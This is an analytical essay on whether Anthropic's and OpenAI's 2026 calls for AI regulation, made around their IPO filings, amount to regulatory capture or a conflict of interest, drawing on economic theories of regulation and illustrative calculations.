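# AI companies that ask for regulation before raising money: conflicts of interest and the regulatory-capture critique

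## The companies, their share offerings and the charge against them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Both are frontier developers, meaning that their models are at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2026 their chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for binding rules on such models while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics replied that the rules would protect the companies asking for them and shut out rivals that are smaller or release their models openly, a charge usually called regulatory capture.

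The charge of regulatory capture is often accompanied by a weaker one, conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is an interest that could bias someone's judgment, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has one when that company appears in her court, even if she would rule fairly. A conflict can be identified from what people stand to gain and what they are deciding, without knowing their motives. By that standard Amodei and Altman obviously have one, since each runs a company whose value a law on frontier AI could raise or lower. Regulatory capture is when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Because capture is an outcome, establishing it takes much more, including an actual rule and evidence about whom it helps.

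An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before an IPO, a US company files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The company may first submit the S-1 confidentially so that regulators can review its finances before investors see them, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) explained when OpenAI did this.

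### The sequence of 2026

On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. The total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft S-1, which gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC finished its review. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had "recently" submitted its own draft and said it was disclosing this because it expected a leak.

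The policy documents came out in the same fortnight, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* set the two series side by side. In the first week of June, an Anthropic paper called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries. On the day OpenAI announced its filing, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier development. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. A day later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", with compulsory outside testing and government power to block releases.

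Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance and of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Only the first accusation describes regulatory capture, because the lock-in would require a law. Frightening scenarios might impress customers and investors even if Congress never passed anything.

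On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), urging the industry to slow how fast its models improve and asking governments to make every frontier company admit outside evaluators. The same day, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out a 2026 offering because current safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". OpenAI still had its draft S-1 with the SEC, so the delay only postponed its conflict of interest.

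Anthropic went ahead with its offering, filing its S-1 publicly on 26 October and starting to trade on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest IPO in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that Anthropic sold roughly 956 million of the 980 million shares and existing holders sold the rest. Eleven days later, on 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined federal legislation built on five principles.

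The calls for regulation did not all come before Anthropic raised money. Amodei's June essay appeared after the private round had closed and the draft S-1 had been submitted. His November outline came after Anthropic had sold its shares, so it cannot have raised the price the company got for them. The June and September essays appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell, so they are probably better evidence for a critic arguing from timing.

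### An older accusation

In May 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old and OpenAI was not close to a share offering, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Such a requirement is a clear barrier to entry, because a firm without a licence cannot operate, and Altman proposed it while leading the company with the best-known product in the field.

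Two years later, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* paired Altman's 2023 appeal to lawmakers with a newer one from Amodei, who had written a guest essay in *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard, with state laws filling the gap until there was one. The libertarian magazine concluded that "if Amodei gets his way, Anthropic would face less competition", but the article barely explains how. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the magazine that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome. The claim about competition is unsupported, however, because the article never compares the burden on Anthropic with the burden on other companies.

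In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of stoking fear as a strategy for regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for state laws that in his view were hurting startups.

The share offerings therefore caused neither the companies' requests for regulation nor the accusation against them. This weakens the crudest version of the critique, that the companies began to worry about safety only when they prepared to sell shares. It is a weaker answer to critics who point out that the requests grew. In 2025 Anthropic backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures; by June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to stop a release. In the June essay, Amodei attributed the change to new evidence. He wrote that disclosure was the right demand while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and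 that the hacking abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had since shown that they were real. The timing fits his explanation, but it would also fit a company seeking stricter rules to protect a fast-growing business.

### The charge as a chain of claims

Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, spelled the argument out: Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and this eliminates startups and open-source models as competitors. That is several claims in one sentence. With the share offering added there are four, and each could turn out false while the others held:

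- The rule burdens the proposer's rivals more, relative to their size, than it burdens the proposer.
- The proposer gains from that difference.
- The gain is worth more around a financing event, meaning a private funding round or a public share offering.
- The proposer can shape the rule.

The regulatory-capture charge depends mostly on the claim that regulation would burden some companies more than others. Kahn reported that Amodei, answering Sacks on this point, wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies down while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check this against the texts of the bills. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei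 wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If so, other large developers would also have to catch up. Amodei's answer to Sacks does not address this concern, because an exemption for startups would not help those developers.

A rule that burdens rivals benefits the company proposing it only if it brings that company customers, higher prices or more time in the lead, which is less certain than critics tend to assume. A government that can block a dangerous release is most likely to use that power on the company with the most capable model, and by Karpf's own account Anthropic was winning the race. Sacks warned that an AI agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", but Anthropic's models would have to wait too. His two complaints can both be true, since a rule may hurt every developer and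 still hurt Anthropic's rivals more. But he would have to show that rivals would be hurt more, and a delay that applies to every developer is not evidence of that.

To link calls for regulation to financing, critics mostly point to timing, which is almost worthless as evidence in Anthropic's case. The company closed one private round in February 2026, another in May and its IPO in November, so anything Amodei published between February and the end of November appeared within about three months of a financing event. Signs that investors paid more for the shares because they expected a rule would be better evidence. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported a steep rise in the shares on the day of the November essay, but a single day's rise shows little when the stock is so volatile. On its first afternoon of trading, it had fallen from almost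 $115 to around $95 with no essay to explain the drop.

Anthropic seems to have had more influence on state laws than on federal ones. Amodei writes that the company helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and it has published its own draft of a federal testing law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal legislation as "largely stalled" by the end of November. The Democrats' takeover of both houses of Congress in January may change that. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a sceptical report in the conservative *National Review*, described a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside the company. Because Congress has passed no law, critics at the federal level are accusing the company of attempting capture and predicting what would happen if it succeeded.

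The charge depends more on the claim of unequal burden than on the link to financing. Sacks made his accusation in 2025, before anyone had filed an S-1, and it would stand even if the link to financing were wrong. Without the unequal burden, only the conflict of interest would remain, which nobody seriously disputes.

### Motive, effect and merit

Even if all four claims were true, they would show only that a company had sought a rule and profited from it. Capture means that the rule serves the industry *instead of* the public, and a rule can serve both. People keep having the same arguments about Anthropic and OpenAI partly because they merge three questions: why the company wants the rule (motive), what the rule would do to competition (effect), and whether the public would be better off with it (merit).

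The companies' motives are the most heated part of the dispute and the part with the weakest evidence. The investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. A second-hand remark that the company denies is weak evidence, and the companies' actions are a better guide. The Next Web observed that calling for international coordination "costs nothing" and that the real commitments are the model launches and IPO filings. Karpf drew a similar conclusion from the offering, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", though he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine.

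Whether that follows depends on Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory, which Karpf does not share. According to the theory, a careful company that succeeds commercially pushes its competitors towards safer practice, and has more influence if it is in the lead. Someone who believes this has a reason to raise a great deal of money because he is worried about AI. But a founder with no worries would do roughly the same, so conduct that fits the theory can hardly count as evidence of sincerity, nor is it evidence of insincerity.

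The critics Baker and Sacks also have a conflict of interest by the definition that applies to Amodei. Both invest in technology companies for a living, and rules on AI could change the value of their investments.

A rule's effect does not depend on the motives of the person asking for it. Karpf's essay treats the two separately. He writes of Amodei, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying", and a little later calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". An executive can sincerely ask for a rule that shuts out his competitors, or cynically ask for one that leaves them alone, just to gain a reputation for responsibility.

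Kahn argues that a rule may favour large firms and still be worth having. He concedes that restaurant chains probably cope with food-safety regulation more easily than family restaurants do, since compliance gets cheaper with scale and chains can afford lobbyists. Yet the public is better off with the regulation, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that an advantage for big firms is not enough to condemn a rule. But it is little help in judging how much harm that advantage would do in AI, where only a handful of companies work at the frontier and losing one competitor would matter far more than losing one restaurant.

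Several of Sacks's objections also concern the merits of regulation. He says that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. This objection would be just as strong or weak if a university had drafted the bill. A proposal can also win support on its merits despite deep suspicion of whoever proposed it. In the article in which Reason accused Amodei of trying to keep competitors off the market, Mittelsteadt called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go".

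## How a rule can favour the firms it binds

A company can profit from asking the government to regulate it, even if the rules raise its costs. Economists worked out how in the 1970s and 1980s, writing about oil refiners, airlines and truckers. Their theories specify which rules a profit-seeking company would want and when those rules would increase its profits. Checking the accusation of regulatory capture against Anthropic and OpenAI requires knowing both.

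### Why an industry would want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can compel people, which no company can do. An industry with political influence can use that power to get subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or keep new competitors out.

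Stigler argued that industries often ask for restrictions instead of subsidies because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost the public at least $5 billion a year. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but the refiners would have had to share it with every new entrant. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed road carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while trucks carried more and more freight.

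Stigler argued that voters tolerate this because each loses too little from any one rule to study it, while the industry gains enough to supply politicians with votes and money. Organised opponents can change the outcome. He found that states more often required licences for occupations that served the general public than for those that worked mainly for businesses, which had an incentive to resist.

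The details of a rule sometimes show who benefits from it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Road wear can hardly explain this difference, which favoured the railways.

Even in Stigler's theory, large incumbents do not get everything they want, because small firms also have political influence and tend to receive better terms than efficiency would justify. The smallest refineries, for example, got import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8%. An exemption for small AI companies is therefore compatible with the theory, since it may be one of the concessions needed to pass a law. Stigler's statistical evidence was thinner than the paper's fame suggests. In his analysis of when states began to license eleven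 occupations, more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant.

### Voters, bootleggers and Baptists

In Stigler's account, an industry gets more or less the regulation it wants in return for its political support. Sam Peltzman, in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976), modelled a politician who needs support from both consumers and the industry. The industry's support grows with its profits, and consumers' support falls as prices rise. Such a politician would never allow the full monopoly price, because profit is at its peak there and a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing but saves every customer money. The politician keeps cutting until a further cut would lose as much support from the industry as it would win from consumers, which leaves the price somewhere between the competitive and monopoly levels. Peltzman also concluded that regulation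 would tend to favour producers in slumps and consumers in booms. In AI, where voters worry about more than prices, the politician would face the same trade-off over risks and jobs.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* described a coalition that neither Stigler nor Peltzman had singled out. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, expecting businesses to oppose the costly ones. He found that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of those rules. His explanation is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, do so because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. The moral case gives politicians a public reason to vote for the law, and the people who profit from it can help them get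 elected.

The coalition is most informative where the two groups want different things. Bootleggers and Baptists would both like the bars to close, but only the Baptists would welcome police raids on the bootleggers' stills.

AI does not fit the story neatly, because a single company can contain both groups: employees who fear the technology and shareholders who would profit from a rule. Opponents of regulation are just as mixed, with people who believe in open software on principle campaigning alongside investors whose companies depend on open models.

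Yandle also argued that regulators like simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. But uniform requirements tend to cost small companies more in proportion to their size, so a rule can favour large companies even if none of them lobbied for it.

### When a costly rule pays

A company gains from a rule that also binds it when:

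*profit won from rivals' exit or higher prices > its own added compliance cost + profit on the sales it loses because of the rule*

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses how a rule can benefit a dominant firm that must also follow it, in a market where the other competitors are a fringe of small firms. If the dominant firm persuades the government to make a product standard compulsory, the fringe firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price at which it can sell its old output rises by more than its average cost does.

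No rival has to close for this to work. The dominant firm also profits immediately, whereas a firm that uses predatory pricing sells at a loss and hopes to recover the money after its rivals have gone. A standard that excludes rivals may cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

How far the price rises depends on both customers and rivals. For small changes, the model implies:

*price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost × (1 − s)f ÷ [(1 − s)f + d]*

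Here *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and the elasticities *f* and *d* measure how strongly the fringe's supply and customers' demand respond to the price. If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1, the fraction is one third. A rule that added $3 to the rivals' cost of producing one more unit would then raise the price by $1, and the dominant firm would gain if its own average cost rose by less than that. When customers can easily switch to something the rule does not cover, *d* is large and the gain shrinks towards zero. In AI, that alternative could be an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from a country with no such rule.

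Salop and Scheffman distinguished harm to rivals from harm to consumers. A rule that only raises costs and prices leaves the public worse off. If the rule also makes the product more valuable to customers, they may be better off even at the higher price. Salop and Scheffman's calculation leaves out people who never buy the product, but protecting them is a large part of the argument for regulating AI.

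The economic model is about marginal costs, the costs of serving one more customer. Testing an AI model before release costs roughly the same whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million, so much of the cost of AI regulation would be fixed. A fixed cost gives a company no reason to charge more. It affects competition only by driving a company out of the market or keeping one from entering.

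*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can gain by raising everybody's fixed costs, including its own. It gains if its own added cost is smaller than the extra profit it makes with one competitor fewer. This can be true even when its added cost is as high as its rivals' or higher.

In an invented example, three identical developers each earn $225 million a year before fixed costs of $150 million, for a profit of $75 million. A rule adds $80 million to each developer's fixed costs. If all three stayed, each would lose $5 million a year, so one leaves. With less competition, the remaining two each earn $400 million before fixed costs. After fixed costs of $230 million, each makes a profit of $170 million, more than twice what it made before the rule.

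A company can gain from a rule that burdens every firm equally if there are few competitors and one of them is close to leaving the market. Evidence of equal burdens would therefore not by itself disprove an accusation of capture. But a company that sought such a rule would have to be confident that it would not be the one to leave.

### One rule, three versions

Most of the argument about AI concerns companies of very different sizes. Suppose a rule costs every developer $30 million a year (again, the figures are invented). Big has revenue of $10 billion and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Small has revenue of $100 million and a profit of $20 million. The table compares this rule with two variations.

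| Version of the rule | Cost to Small, as a share of revenue | Cost to Big, as a share of revenue | Change in Big's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays $30 million | 30% | 0.3% | Between +$10 million and −$30 million |
| Developers with revenue under $500 million are exempt | None | 0.3% | −$30 million |
| The same exemption, plus a three-month delay for the most capable new model | None | 6.3% | −$630 million |

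Under the first version, Small cannot afford to comply and closes. Big's gain is less certain than the percentages suggest, because it has spent $30 million and gets back only what it earns from Small's former customers. If all of them move to Big, it makes $40 million from them and is $10 million better off. If half choose another supplier, Big is $10 million worse off. It needs three quarters of them to break even.

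The rule is better for Big if it shuts out many firms. If it shut out ten companies like Small, a quarter of their combined business would bring Big $100 million, for a net gain of $70 million. Shutting out a single small company could matter just as much if that company would otherwise have grown into a large one. This is probably the critics' best answer to the claim that startups are too small for a company like Anthropic to bother excluding.

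Big's own cost may also be much lower than $30 million. If it already does the required testing voluntarily, the rule adds nothing to its costs, and it benefits from every customer it wins from Small. This is why it matters for competition that, as Karpf observes, Amodei wants the whole industry to do what Anthropic already does. But a company that pays for safety measures may also want a law for an innocent reason, which is to stop competitors from undercutting it by skipping those measures.

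Once the rule exempts developers with revenue under $500 million, Small stays in business and Big pays $30 million and gets nothing in return. A third company, Middle, has revenue just below the line and also keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar. Crossing the line would cost Middle $30 million, so it would need about $75 million in extra sales to break even. If it expects to reach $550 million, it does better by staying just under $500 million. If it crossed anyway, compliance would take about 6% of its revenue, twenty times Big's share. Big might pick up the sales that Middle gives up, but the profit on all of them would not quite cover Big's own $30 million.

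Exempting the smallest companies from a rule protects them but can shift the disadvantage to mid-sized ones. There is some evidence of this across the American economy. According to a Cato Institute summary of their work, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic found that compliance takes up a larger share of wages at companies with around 500 employees than at smaller or larger ones.

There can still be a case for exempting small firms. Brock and Evans (1985) showed in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* that when compliance costs large firms less per unit, lighter rules for small firms can make some people better off and nobody worse off, though only under certain conditions. But in Kaplow's (2017) model, from *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, some firms cluster at the exemption threshold, and exempt firms can cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because harmful activity moves to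 them. In that model, it may be best to have no exemption, even when compliance is very expensive.

For AI, Kaplow's concern depends heavily on how the law measures size. A young company can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a powerful model before it has much revenue, so a law that exempts firms with low revenue could leave out a developer whose model is as dangerous as Big's. A threshold based on the computation used in training would be more likely to include that developer, but it would give other developers a reason to train slightly smaller models to stay below it.

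In the third version, the government also tests any model above a certain capability level and delays its release by three months. Only Big has such a model, which would have earned it an extra $200 million in profit each month. The delay costs Big $600 million on top of the $30 million, so it would have to win almost $1.6 billion in sales from its rivals to break even. Those rivals also have three months to catch up. Big would lose less if its customers waited for the new model.

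A company that cared only about profit would therefore be foolish to ask for this version if it expected to lead, though it might like it very much if it expected to be second. If all the leading companies had to slow down together, however, each could spend less on keeping up with the others. Salop and Scheffman noted that cost increases that fall equally on all firms can raise an entire industry's profits if barriers to entry protect it and customers have few alternatives.

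### Weakening the rules instead

In the version with a plain exemption, Big loses $30 million if the law passes. If it cares only about profit, it should lobby against the law, because blocking it would save Big that money whatever its rivals did. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it corrosive capture when organised companies make a rule, or its enforcement, weaker than the public interest requires. They think most of the capture people have worried about in recent decades is of this kind.

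Companies can organise more easily to remove a rule than to create a barrier to entry, because removing a rule saves all of them money, whereas a barrier sets companies in the same industry against each other. One method of removing rules that Carpenter and Moss describe is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal bank regulators used preemption to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to the banks those regulators supervised.

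For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts who did not then work for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of these experts also feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Companies' use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those three experts doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products, which is no longer true of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter compared with "billion-dollar training runs". This argument is stronger, because $30 million is only 3% of a billion. But it applies to companies trying to reach the frontier, and much less to a small developer that adapts somebody else's open model.

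Whether companies strengthen a rule or weaken it, Carpenter and Moss want much better evidence than people usually offer before they call the result capture. Stigler had recommended deducing the purpose of a law from its effects. The trouble is that almost any law makes somebody better off, so anyone looking for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things:

- an account of the public interest that is definite enough to be wrong;
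- evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- evidence that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". The letter is evidence of what one man with a stake in the matter predicted, not of what the commission did, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. An AI executive's private remark about the benefits of regulation would likewise be evidence only of what that executive expected.

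The test is difficult to apply to AI from the start. When Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested reading the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed. That could help in judging how an agency carries out a law, but not in judging a federal AI law that does not yet exist.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent. If Amodei sincerely but mistakenly believes that a rule would protect the public, his success in getting it passed would not count as capture, even if the rule ruined his competitors. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are more common at present.

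Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement. It is weak when industry influence has made a rule worse but the rule still does more good than harm. Kahn's comparison with food-safety regulation would be weak capture at most. In the book's conclusion, they write that there is no longer compelling evidence for the old view that powerful incumbents inevitably buy barriers to entry.

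### What the theories predict about AI

If Stigler is right, AI companies will ask for control over who enters the market more than for government money. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 fits this prediction closely. We would also expect rules like the Texas truck limits, which burden competitors but do little about the danger that supposedly justifies them. After a law passed, the number of companies allowed to build frontier models would stay flat while the market grew.

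Peltzman's model suggests that laws will contain concessions to voters that the companies never requested, and will be tougher on the industry while it is booming. A law that followed one company's draft on every disputed point would be evidence against the model.

If Yandle's account is right, AI companies and safety campaigners will support the same bills but disagree about particular clauses. The clauses to watch are those that would make the public safer and cost the company money without hurting its rivals. Legal liability for the damage a model does might be one. A company that kept supporting such clauses would be behaving like one of Yandle's Baptists, who support a rule for moral reasons.

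The work on raising rivals' costs predicts that companies will support requirements they already meet and resist any whose cost rises with capability, at least if they expect to be in the lead. Amodei's request that the government be able to block releases does not fit this prediction well. It would fit better if he expected blocks to be rare or to affect mostly other companies.

A company seeking corrosive capture would publicly support regulation in general while lobbying for narrower coverage, later deadlines or weak enforcement. A request for federal preemption would fit this pattern if the federal rule were weaker than the state laws it replaced.

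An exemption for small developers does little to show which of these explanations is right, because a sincere company would offer one to avoid harming startups, and a cynical one might accept it to get a law that burdened its mid-sized rivals. Disputes over individual clauses should be more revealing, because a company may have to choose between the safer rule and the more profitable one.

Stigler's theory also gives a reason to doubt that a strong barrier to entry would get through Congress. He expected industries to win such favours when the losers were scattered and inattentive. The likely losers from strict AI rules include some of the richest and best-organised investors in the country. Wei and colleagues note that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy".

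## What a share offering adds to the conflict of interest

A law that holds back a company's rivals doesn't raise the company's profits until it takes effect, and Congress has passed no such law. A share offering could let the company collect part of the gain sooner, because investors pay for the profits they expect. If the company convinces them that a favourable rule is coming, it can sell shares at a higher price, and it keeps the money even if the rule is never adopted.

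Anthropic sold about 956 million shares in November, so each extra dollar on the share price brought the company almost $1 billion. But those shares were only about 7% of its roughly 13.3 billion. If a policy essay had raised the share price by 1%, Anthropic's owners would have been about $11 billion richer on paper, and the sale would have turned about $0.8 billion of that into cash. Most of the financial incentive comes from owning the company, and it existed long before the IPO.

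The incentive to keep the share price up also outlasted the sale. Up to 303 million previously restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). That many shares would have been worth about $32 billion at the closing price on 30 November. Amodei's essay of that day could still have affected the price these holders would get.

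### Why a call for regulation might raise the price

Critics mostly worry that regulation would protect the company from rivals. If investors expect a rule to hold back competitors, they should expect higher profits and pay more for the shares. This requires them to believe that the rule will pass and that it will hurt other companies more. In 2026, they had good reason to doubt that Congress would pass anything soon.

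A call for regulation can also work as advertising, because anyone who warns that a model is dangerous is also claiming that it is very capable. On 30 November, Anthropic's shares soared on rumours that it had used AI to find a way of breaking widely used encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, thought the publicity alone had helped the price. If he is right, investors will pay for signs of an alarming ability even when no law is in prospect.

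Anthropic's S-1 prospectus, however, played down the danger of AI "quite a lot", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his long review of the filing, he concluded that the company wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". If Anthropic thought fear sold shares, it would have had little reason to play down the danger in the document its investors were most likely to consult.

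A reputation for safety may be worth more than either of these. Business customers want a supplier they can trust with their data, and some researchers will work only for a company they consider responsible. In the critical article *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) called Anthropic's openness about danger "good PR" that makes it look trustworthy to a suspicious public. But outsiders can damage this reputation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut.

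Finally, a company might want a record of having warned about the dangers of AI. If one of its models caused a disaster, it could tell Congress and the public that it had asked for rules and not got them. Investors might value this as a kind of insurance. But the record could easily backfire in court, because the victims' lawyers would quote the same warnings to prove that the company knew of the danger.

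### Why it might lower the price

The rules Amodei wants would slow down Anthropic's own releases. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI models to build better ones, and the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Amodei is asking for legal limits on the same activity. An investor who believes the business plan should see such limits as a serious drawback, unless they restrict every rival equally.

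Compliance also costs money, though not much for a company of this size. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, a rule costing $30 million a year would take less than 0.05% of annual revenue. Skilled staff are harder to replace than money, and Nolan reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

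The government might also punish the company for its views. Donald Trump attacked Amodei in a social media post in September, sarcastically calling him a "perfect little angel". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic has warned investors it could face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk and facing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. The Pentagon case grew out of limits that Anthropic wanted on military uses of Claude, not its calls for regulation, but these disputes still give investors a reason to take the risk of political punishment seriously.

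### When speaking up pays

Whether a call for regulation raises a company's value depends on how these effects add up:

*change in value = change in the chance of a law × (protection − cost of the law) + reputation − expected retaliation*

*Protection* is what the company would gain from weaker competition if the law passed, and *cost of the law* is what it would lose through compliance and slower releases. *Reputation* is what the company gains just by being heard, including advertising and a record of having warned.

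The figures in this example are invented. A company is worth $1,000 billion. Its chief executive publishes an essay that raises the chance of a law passing from 20% to 25%, and the law would cost the company $60 billion. The essay brings in customers and recruits worth $2 billion, but it also creates a 10% chance of government retaliation that would cost $30 billion, which is an expected loss of $3 billion.

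If the law offered no protection, the essay would reduce the company's value by $4 billion (5% of $60 billion, plus $3 billion, minus $2 billion). To break even, the company would need protection worth $80 billion, or 8% of its value. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

| Rise in the chance of a law | Reputation | Expected retaliation | Protection needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
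| 5 points | $2 billion | $3 billion | $80 billion |
| 5 points | $5 billion | $3 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 points | $6 billion | $3 billion | None |
| 5 points | $2 billion | $6 billion | $140 billion |
| 25 points | $2 billion | $3 billion | $64 billion |

When an essay barely changes a law's chance of passing, the side effects of publishing it matter far more to the company than the law does. Each extra $1 billion the company gains in reputation reduces by $20 billion the protection it needs from the law to break even. With a reputation gain of $6 billion, or 0.6% of its value, the company breaks even on an essay calling for a law that would only hurt it. So critics who suspect a financial motive behind a federal proposal that is unlikely to pass would have a stronger case if they accused the company of marketing rather than regulatory capture.

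The contents of the law matter much more where a company has real influence over the outcome, as Anthropic seems to have had in some states. In the last row, the company needs protection worth little more than the law's cost. Critics looking for capture should probably start with the bills a company helped to pass.

In a share offering, the price depends on what investors believe about the law and its effects, so the company could gain from an essay that makes a protective law look more likely than it is. It could also lose if investors overestimated what the law would cost.

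### What Anthropic told investors about its advocacy

A company going public must use the risk factors section of its S-1 to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's begins on page 26 of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Lansing quotes the passages on political advocacy at length. Anthropic says there that it will probably keep supporting rules that could "increase our compliance burdens", restrict how it develops and releases products, "or otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". It adds that policymakers may not adopt the approaches it supports, and that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It also warns that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors".

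Taken at face value, this contradicts the regulatory-capture charge. Critics say the rules would help Anthropic against its competitors, but Anthropic told investors that the rules might hurt it against them. Its wording does vary slightly. When the company discusses industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development, it warns of slower growth but omits the phrase "relative to competitors", which it uses in another passage. Perhaps the lawyers saw that such standards would slow competitors too, or perhaps they just phrased the same warning in two ways.

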